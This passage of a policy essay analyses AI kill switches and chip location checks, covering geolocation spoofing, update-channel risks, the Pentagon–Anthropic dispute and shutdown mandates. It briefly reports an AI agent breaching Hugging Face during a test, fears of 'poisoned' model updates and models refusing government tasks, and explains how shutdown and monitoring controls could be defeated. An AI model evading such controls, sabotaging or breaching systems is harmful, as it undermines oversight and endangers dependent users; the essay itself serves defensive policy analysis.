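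An attacker could make the second outcome much worse by slowing the traffic between a data centre and the landmarks, since delay makes a chip look farther away. This takes no stolen key. It would cause a wave of confusing alarms if the chips only reported their location, but could shut down the whole data centre if they were geofenced. The attacker might also break into the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

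Software that reports a chip's location would be fairly easy to turn into software that disables the chip. CAIS Action Fund cites the ability to add location checks to existing chips through a software update as an advantage, but a later update could change what that software does. Nvidia's ordinary management tools let a program with administrator rights reset a GPU or lower its power limit. A new version of the location software could use those tools to interrupt work without changing the hardware, and so could a hacker who took over its updates. Vendors that issue signed updates already have much of this power, even without location checks.

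An owner's protection depends on being able to inspect the location-checking software, refuse updates to it and remove it. The owner can do all three if the software is an open-source program on their own server, but may not be able to if it is in firmware that only the vendor can write and the rules require the latest version. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment of June 2026 would accept either kind of check.

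Some supporters of location checks also suggest restricting chips that fail them. IAPS suggests that regulators could use "region locking" to disable chips whose location they cannot verify, much as some printers reject cartridges sold in another region. Under the unsigned memo's proposal, chips could slow down or deactivate after failed checks, but only once engineers had thoroughly tested the system's accuracy and security.

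A smuggler can defeat a location check by disconnecting the chip. The authorities would know that the chip had stopped replying, but not where it was or who had it. If chips stopped working after a month without replying, disconnecting them would no longer help the smuggler. But that rule would turn the location check into a licence-based switch, and an outage or an attack on the landmarks could then shut down honest owners' chips too.

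Regulators can instead punish people without disabling the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, who also worked on CSET's guide to kill switches, told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that location checks help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. He thought preventing smuggling completely would be impossible. If 500 chips sold through one reseller stopped responding to checks in the same week, the government could investigate and the manufacturer could refuse to supply that reseller again. This would deter a middleman who hoped to sell more chips, but it would do little to the buyer in China who already had them.

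### What a breach would reveal

A location system that cannot disable anything may still help an attacker choose targets. CAIS Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House amendment does not guarantee this, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information.

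A spy who copied that record would learn which foreign companies and governments had the most computing power, and roughly where they kept it. In a war, the record could help an enemy decide which data centres to bomb or sabotage. The users' names might be more sensitive than the locations, since a large commercial data centre is hard to hide and a ping-based check cannot pick out a single building. A leak would do more harm to a defence contractor with 200 chips in an ordinary office park, because those chips are otherwise easy to hide.

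Network addresses are another weak point. In the unsigned memo's procedure, the first landmark to hear from a chip passes the chip's address to other landmarks nearby. The owner also has to let the landmarks through the firewall, which normally blocks unexpected messages from outside. A hacker who broke into one landmark could therefore obtain a list of valuable machines and a possible route to them. Having each chip start every connection would reduce this risk, because the firewall could keep blocking incoming ones.

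The simplest protection is to collect less data. A landmark could record only that a chip was outside the forbidden countries, then delete the measurements. The Heritage Foundation argues that timing-based checks can protect privacy because they need no data beyond what confirms the location. IAPS sees clear advantages in more precise locations, such as detecting large clusters of chips, but concedes that precision may have drawbacks for privacy. A government that wanted to find secret AI projects as well as smuggled chips would have a reason to keep precise location data, which a spy would also want.

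### Nvidia's own tracking software

Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service Nvidia announced in December 2025, was optional at first. NVIDIA's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* describes a program that customers install on their own servers. It sends data on power use, temperature, workload, settings and errors to a cloud service, where the customer can view all its GPUs together or by site. Nvidia said the software can read this data but "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations".

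The version that Nvidia released generally in May 2026 also offers remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and software state that can be checked from a distance. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the program collects measurements from the GPU and signs them with a certificate on the device. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 gets the monitoring without attestation, even though the location-check demonstrations used that chip.

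Neither post explains how the service locates a chip. Attestation can prove that a reply came from a genuine GPU with unmodified firmware, but the GPU could be in any country. To rule out a forbidden location, Nvidia would have to combine attestation with timing or some other evidence.

Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can verify that the current version only reads data. This is much better evidence than a promise. The published code does not let them inspect the cloud service that receives the data or know what a future version might do. While the service was optional, a customer who disliked an update could remove the program.

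Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that foreign "neoclouds", or GPU rental companies, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which was already monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

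Making the software compulsory is compatible with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's statement, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A neocloud that has to run a program to buy chips does not fully control it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, was willing to accept the tool, but under commercial pressure. He told Martin that his firm would adopt it if doing so helped the firm get approval for GPUs.

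The requirement shows that a vendor can enforce location checks without a kill switch. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that removed the location-checking software, but the company's existing chips would keep running. A hacker who stole Nvidia's customer records could not use that penalty to shut down a data centre.

### Checks without a network connection

Some data centres have no connection to the outside world, often because their owners handle secret work. Chips there cannot answer pings, so they have to be checked another way. CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several methods of electronic location. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals may not reach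 a chip inside a data centre and can be faked. IAPS reports that researchers built a device to fake them for about $200.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. The comparison didn't account for the risk of sabotage, which is lower with inspections.

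An inspector can look for missing chips by checking a sample rather than every chip. Suppose a data centre should contain 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly sold 500 of them. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%. If the owner has sold only 50, the chance falls to about 26%. The owner could move chips the day after the visit, so inspections need to be frequent. Nvidia plans to continue its own visits to customers' sites alongside Fleet Intelligence.

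The House amendment would also accept regular statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for. The company would have to be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of a company that is, or be approved by the Secretary as reliable. The American parent would have to certify secure control of the chips throughout their working lives, including during repair and disposal. A statement gives hackers no way into a data centre, but its reliability depends on the company's honesty. It is reasonable evidence from a large American cloud company, which could lose billions of dollars in business by lying, but weak evidence from a new reseller.

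These methods can be combined, and the amendment would let the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and companies. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise offers policymakers a choice of methods they could introduce in about a year. An allied government's secret data centre might receive inspectors and stay off the network, while a new cloud company near a smuggling route might have to accept both pings and surprise visits.

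## Can the lawful holder of the switch be the threat?

Yes, a company or government that lawfully controls a switch can use it, or threaten to use it, against the people who depend on the AI, without having to break into any system. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models three days after their release because the US government ordered it to. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, partly because the company could influence how its models behaved.

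Many defences against hackers do not work against a government that lawfully holds the switch. Checking the signature on a shutdown order does not help when the signature is genuine, and requiring a second official's approval does not help when both officials work for the same government. A hacker also usually loses access once the victim finds out, whereas a government can announce its power and benefit from the threat without carrying it out.

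The threat of a cut-off gives more leverage the longer the victim would need to find a replacement. Suppose a ministry runs its tax system on a foreign AI service. Its contract guarantees 30 days' notice of a cut-off, but moving to another provider would take 180 days. The ministry would be without the service for 150 days, so the provider, or a government that can give the provider orders, could demand a lot in return for keeping the service running.

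### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

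On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

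Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its models or change their behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later he told the California court it was "reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation.

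Michael's evidence was thin. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael also recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception to either of the two restrictions.

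Anthropic replied in an April filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". It told the California court that it only hands over the model, which then runs on machines controlled by the government or its contractors, where Anthropic cannot see what users ask or change the model. Even the ban on autonomous weapons was only a contract term, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

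The government changed its argument rather than rebut this evidence. In his next statement to the court, a week after his warning about a shutdown, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

Anthropic would have needed a management channel into the Pentagon's systems to shut down a running model, and it had none, but it could influence the next model as long as the Pentagon wanted one. Influencing the next model is slower, and the customer has some protection. Each new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before using it. But testers cannot try every request, so they might miss a model trained to fail in rare circumstances. Chip buyers who depend on a vendor's firmware updates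 face much the same risk.

The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Even a customer with its own copy of the model, a very large budget and several other suppliers could not replace Claude immediately.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not an open contract dispute. She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and pointed out that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update if they wanted to. Unlike them, Anthropic had argued with the government in public, so she concluded that designating it a supply chain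 risk was unlawful retaliation for its speech.

Michael's conduct helped her reach this view. Officials rarely try to finish a deal with a company they believe is about to sabotage them, but on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that law. On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition requires no bad motive because it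 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The judges had earlier asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The answer about the period before delivery decided the matter. Katsas accepted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one case, discussed in the California order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

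Anthropic had no kill switch, but the majority still ruled against it because the Pentagon would need new versions of the AI, which Anthropic would train. The majority wrote, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

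Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's decision "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She argued in her opinion that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive interference, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Under that reading, an honest company that openly enforces its terms would not meet the definition. She also pointed out that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

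Henderson's reading seems closer to what people normally mean by a supply chain attack, but the majority's reading better describes what a customer has to worry about. A model that refuses a task fails the user whether its developer meant well or not. But that reasoning extends to every AI company, since they all shape their models' behaviour. A company that built a remote switch to comply with a shutdown mandate would have much more power over its customers than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. One American law could require the switch while another let an agency blacklist the company for having it. Foreign governments could use the same reasoning to exclude American models and chips.

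The majority said that the Secretary could reasonably choose to exclude such companies, not that agencies must. But that discretion creates uncertainty. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less sure of what counts as a risk.

Lin's decision stands alongside the appeals court's, because the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case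 Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the second designation remained in force.

### How an order can do the work of a switch

The February order showed how quickly officials can cut off an AI service with ordinary tools, without a special chip or a signing key. Trump posted it on a Friday afternoon. That day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, told them it would suspend every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Homeland Security later added firewall rules to block its staff from Anthropic's tools.

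In that case the government was stopping its own staff, but in June it acted against the supplier, which affected customers everywhere. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using them. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company withdrew both models to comply. American customers lost them too, probably because it is hard to check the nationality of millions of online users.

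An order like this needs only a government with authority over the company, a penalty the company fears, and the controls its engineers already use to manage its service. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the same arrangement. It gives some protection against hackers, because they cannot forge an order by copying a key and company lawyers will read it before anyone acts, but the lawyers cannot protect customers from a valid order that is unwise.

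The reasons for the June order remain disputed. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways past the models' safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the government never told Anthropic why it had imposed the controls. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), an opinion piece drawing on Axios interviews with White House officials, blamed a political grudge.

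The department lifted the controls on June 30, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described as a review of national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The outage had lasted 19 days. The models were only three days old when they went offline, so few customers can have depended on them, and older Claude models could fill the gap. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would have done far more damage.

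Officials may have had a good reason. If the models' safeguards really were easy to bypass, withdrawing the models was what supporters of a kill switch want governments to be able to do. But a customer in Munich or Seoul had no say in the decision and could not tell whether it was a response to a real emergency or the result of a grudge.

### Europe's fear of a cut-off

Europeans were worrying about American services well before June 2026. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected.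 Both accounts can be true, and neither is reassuring to a European official who might be sanctioned. By the end of October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

A clearer case of pressure came in March 2025, when the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine while pushing it towards a ceasefire. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government portal for commercial satellite images, which cut off access to the images there even though the satellites were still working. Maxar, which supplied many of the images, confirmed the suspension. The United States resumed intelligence sharing after Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

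The European Commission responded to this kind of dependence partly through its own purchasing. In October 2025 it opened a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services and published a framework for judging each bidder's independence. The criteria include whether foreign law could apply to the service and whether Europeans could keep running it without the foreign supplier. This should help EU institutions avoid the services most exposed to foreign control, but €180 million is tiny compared with what Europeans spend on American cloud companies.

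Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic could not have happened the same way in Europe. But European law, which governs what European governments may do to their suppliers, cannot prevent the US government from giving orders to an American company.

### Ways to weaken the holder's power

Contracts are the easiest protection to obtain. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. A contract can also guarantee notice, compensation and help with moving to another supplier. But it cannot authorise a company to disobey the law, and a lawsuit may take longer than the customer can wait. Anthropic filed its challenge in Washington in March 2026 and lost in September.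 In the meantime, the judges refused to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war.

Local hosting helps only if it changes who controls the machines. An American company that runs a data centre in Frankfurt keeps its customers' data nearby, but its managers may still have to obey an order from Washington. A German operator with its own staff and administrator accounts could keep the machines running. The Pentagon had strong control of this kind, so Anthropic could not shut Claude down, but the Pentagon still needed new versions from Anthropic.

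A customer that holds a model's weights is safer still, because no order to the developer can delete them. The weights will slowly become outdated, as the appeals judges pointed out, and running them takes a lot of expensive chips. Holding the weights also defeats emergency shutdowns that might be justified, because a government that can ignore a hostile cut-off can also ignore a warning that its copy has become dangerous.

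A chip-level switch would undo much of this protection. A ministry cannot use the weights on its own servers if a foreign regulator can stop the chips, so a mandate covering exported chips would give that regulator power over customers who had deliberately freed themselves from the AI company's control. Deye's check similarly disabled solar inverters that customers owned and kept at home.

Several states could share control of the switch. If three of five governments had to approve every stop command, no single government could shut down a rival's data centres, but three allies could still shut down those of a country outside the group. In a licence-based scheme, requiring all five governments to sign each renewal would instead let any one of them stop the chips by refusing. Letting any single government renew a licence would remove that threat, but a government friendly to a smuggler could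 then keep the smuggler's chips running. Sharing the switch would also not prevent the chip maker's home government from ordering the company to withhold firmware updates.

Supporters of a switch can also argue that buyers would find a known, limited switch less alarming than a suspected secret one. People do seem to react badly to hidden controls. *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* (Wright, 2026) reported complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared to secretly flag users in China using clues such as their time zone. "Today it's a timezone check," one Reddit user wrote, predicting that sabotage or data theft might follow. In November, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that developers were accusing the company of interfering with competing AI projects. These are allegations, but customers would find quiet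 interference harder to detect than an open shutdown.

If a law published the switch's design, listed the reasons for using it and required a public record of every use, customers could at least plan for it. But a published switch does not rule out a second, secret one, which is why Nvidia found China's accusation about the H20 so hard to disprove. Customers would also have to trust the government to obey its own limits. When Hegseth announced the designation in February, he banned every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this ban, but by then Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

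## Does a duty on operators to be able to stop their own AI carry the same risk?

The risk is usually smaller, because the company that runs an AI system can nearly always stop it already, and a law requiring the company to keep that ability does not give it to an outsider. But a badly designed duty can still make sabotage easier, and its wording affects how much one false shutdown can stop. California's governor vetoed one such duty, Montana's legislature removed another from a bill it then passed, and Congress is considering a third. The European Union has adopted one for high-risk systems.

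### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model and all its derivatives, such as copies and modified versions, but only those "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it did not consider whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

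SB 1047 partly addressed sabotage. It would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated, well-funded attackers. When shutting a model down, they would also have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This second requirement was weak because a developer could have considered the hospitals that relied on its model and still shut it down without warning them or offering a backup. It also would not have stopped a thief using a stolen password.

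The bill placed a separate duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster company had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This gives an outsider a switch over the customer's AI, although cloud companies already have one because they control the machines. The bill did not require cluster companies to consider critical infrastructure or to secure the shutdown function. A hacker who took over a cloud company's controls might have been able to stop many customers' AI at once.

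### Europe's stop button

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, combines a stop function with a security duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring, managing water and electricity supplies, and dispatching emergency services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". The article does not require anyone outside the organisation using the system to have access to the button.

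The words "safe state" matter for preventing sabotage. A factory robot may be safe once its arm stops moving, but an emergency dispatch system is not safe if it just shuts down, because people will keep calling for ambulances.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article's examples are mostly attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data, but its wording seems broad enough to cover someone who uses a stolen password to press the stop button. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust.

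As adopted, the act applies both articles from August 2, 2026 to AI used for purposes it lists, such as hiring and emergency dispatch. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company selling dispatch software would need to confirm that the postponement had taken effect before relying on the later date.

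### What Montana took out

Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) lists Senate Bill 212, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but the law no longer requires such shutdowns.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced, contained a shutdown duty. An organisation using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility had to be able to "disable the artificial intelligence system's control over the infrastructure" and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review that plan every year.

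The version that the Montana Legislature passed has neither requirement. The organisation need only "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised set of guidelines, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement.

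This amendment probably did little to prevent sabotage. The original switch would have disconnected the AI from a single facility, and the organisation running that facility would have controlled the switch. The backup plan would have reduced the harm from any loss of the AI, whether from a hacker, a software fault or a deliberate shutdown.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, resembles Montana's final law. It would require a risk management policy for AI that controls infrastructure, but not a means of stopping that AI. It would also create a public register of the facilities and the AI systems that control them. The register might help a saboteur, although companies would not have to disclose anything that created a security weakness.

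### Shutdown duties in Congress

The House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest 2026 example of a bill that would require operators to be able to shut down their own AI. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The duty would cover companies that offer a model to others as a service, if the model took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year.

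The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the operations that depend on it to "a backup system or an earlier version". These are sensible precautions, but the bill does not oblige the department to adopt them. It also does not explicitly require companies to protect the shutdown function from misuse. The department could cover this in the voluntary standards it must publish under the bill, but those are not due until three months after the binding rule.

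The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Ted Lieu, its sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He and his co-sponsor had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the article, the bill might not have applied to that breach, which began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

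In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought a similar proposal to the Senate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, wrote that it would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, 2026).

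Three other bills under discussion in early December would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This power is different from a duty on operators to keep a working kill switch, though a government might want both.

### What a mandate adds to an existing switch

Companies already sell and use shutdown tools, though no law requires them to. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The largest developers can stop a model everywhere, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government order.

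A hacker who took over an AI company's administrator accounts could cause an outage with or without a mandate. The hacker might also steal data or secretly change how the system behaved, which customers could take much longer to notice than an outage. A law that only requires the company to keep its existing controls adds little to these dangers.

An operator's switch also avoids several weak points of a remote shutdown order from a regulator. The regulator does not need a signing key or a permanent connection to the operator's machines. Operators can build their switches differently, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. An operator loses money whenever its service is down, so it has good reason to prevent false shutdowns. It can also restart the service without asking anyone.

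A mandate can still increase the risk if it leads operators to build a faster switch with a wider reach. Suppose that stopping a service worldwide currently takes an hour and needs four engineers, each with access to a different region. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could face a penalty of up to $20 million for each day that it defied an emergency order, so it might replace the four procedures with one command. An intruder could then stop the service about an hour sooner, using one password instead of four.

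More employees may also need access. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. If two people have to approve every shutdown, a company needs at least nine. A criminal could try to bribe or deceive any of them. The company can limit the damage by giving these employees accounts that can stop the system but not read its data or change its behaviour.

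Attackers would also learn from a public law that every covered company has a shutdown function. SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish a safety plan describing when they would shut a model down. They could have removed details to protect public safety, but a careless developer might have left in enough for an attacker to fake the conditions for a shutdown.

The number of customers matters at least as much as the design. Disconnecting the AI at one water plant, as Montana's original bill envisaged, affects only that plant. The AI Kill Switch Act deliberately covers the largest providers, and a false shutdown of one of them could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. Sabotage may be less likely than with a switch controlled by an outsider, but the harm could still be severe.

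### A stolen login at an ambulance service

Suppose a company runs an AI system that chooses and routes ambulances for 12 control rooms, each receiving 20 emergency calls an hour. A criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password, then uses it to halt the system everywhere. The company takes three hours to lock him out and restart the system. In that time 720 calls arrive, and if the control rooms have no other way to assign ambulances, those callers have to wait.

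The most important safeguard is the ability to return to manual control. Suppose a dispatcher with a map and a radio takes three minutes to assign an ambulance and the AI takes 30 seconds. With manual dispatch, each patient waits about two and a half minutes longer. That could be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest, but it is far better than waiting three hours.

Manual control works only if enough trained people are on duty. Twenty calls at three minutes each would take up a dispatcher's whole hour, so someone working alone would fall behind as soon as several calls arrived together. Two dispatchers could probably cope, but they would need practice. When London's new computerised dispatch system failed in November 1992, staff went back to the paper and radio they had used until its launch nine days earlier. A control room that had relied on AI for ten years might have nobody who remembered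 how to work without it.

Giving each control room its own switch would cut the calls affected from 720 to 60, and neighbouring rooms might be able to take some of those. But separate switches help only if the logins are separate too. If one employee's password works in all 12 rooms, the criminal can use it to operate all 12 switches.

If a shutdown required two people's approval, one stolen password would not be enough to stop the AI. But if the AI began sending ambulances to the wrong town, people could die before a second person woke up and logged in.

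| Safeguard | Calls affected in three hours | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | They wait until the system restarts |
| Manual control | 720 | Each is delayed by about 2.5 minutes |
| Separate switches | 60 | They wait, unless another room can help |
| Manual control and separate switches | 60 | Each is delayed by about 2.5 minutes |
| Two-person approval | 0 | No effect unless the criminal also compromises a second person |

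A good design could combine all these safeguards. Any dispatcher could switch their own room to manual control immediately, but halting all 12 rooms would require two people. A criminal with one dispatcher's login could then disrupt only one room, where staff would carry on by hand.

Unlike the other two safeguards, manual control also limits the harm from a justified shutdown. A company that knows its customers can manage without the AI for a few hours has less reason to hesitate when the system is dangerous. Emergency dispatch is on the EU's high-risk list, and a "safe state" for such a system should mean that ambulances keep moving after the software stops.

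### Copies that a developer cannot stop

An operator's switch cannot stop copies of a model that others are running. Some developers deliberately allow such copies by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and use.

SB 1047 accepted this limit by defining a full shutdown to cover only copies the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise covers companies that run a model and offer it as a service, so a company that only published weights would fall outside its basic definition. The bill would let Homeland Security revise that definition every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, but a new definition could not give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

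For some users this is an advantage. The ambulance service could keep a small open-weight model on its own servers as a backup, and a stolen login at the main AI provider would not affect that model.

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous open-weight model could turn to the cloud companies whose machines were running it. California's cluster duty would have made this possible only when a customer rented enough computing power to train a very large model. The smallest cluster covered by the bill could perform 10^20 calculations a second. At full theoretical speed, it would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations in about 12 days. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and many open-weight models fit on a single rented server. Cloud companies would have to monitor their small customers much more closely to find those copies.

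Cloud companies could not stop a copy running on the owner's hardware. If the owner refused to cooperate, the authorities could seize the machine or cut its power, provided they could find it and had jurisdiction there. Otherwise they would need a switch inside the chip, such as the "operating license" that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, according to Axios.

That would be a crude way to stop one model, because chips do not normally identify the model they are running. As with a switch against smuggling, every chip of that type would need the switch, so honest owners would also risk a false shutdown.

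## Can a shutdown mechanism be built that is hard to hijack?

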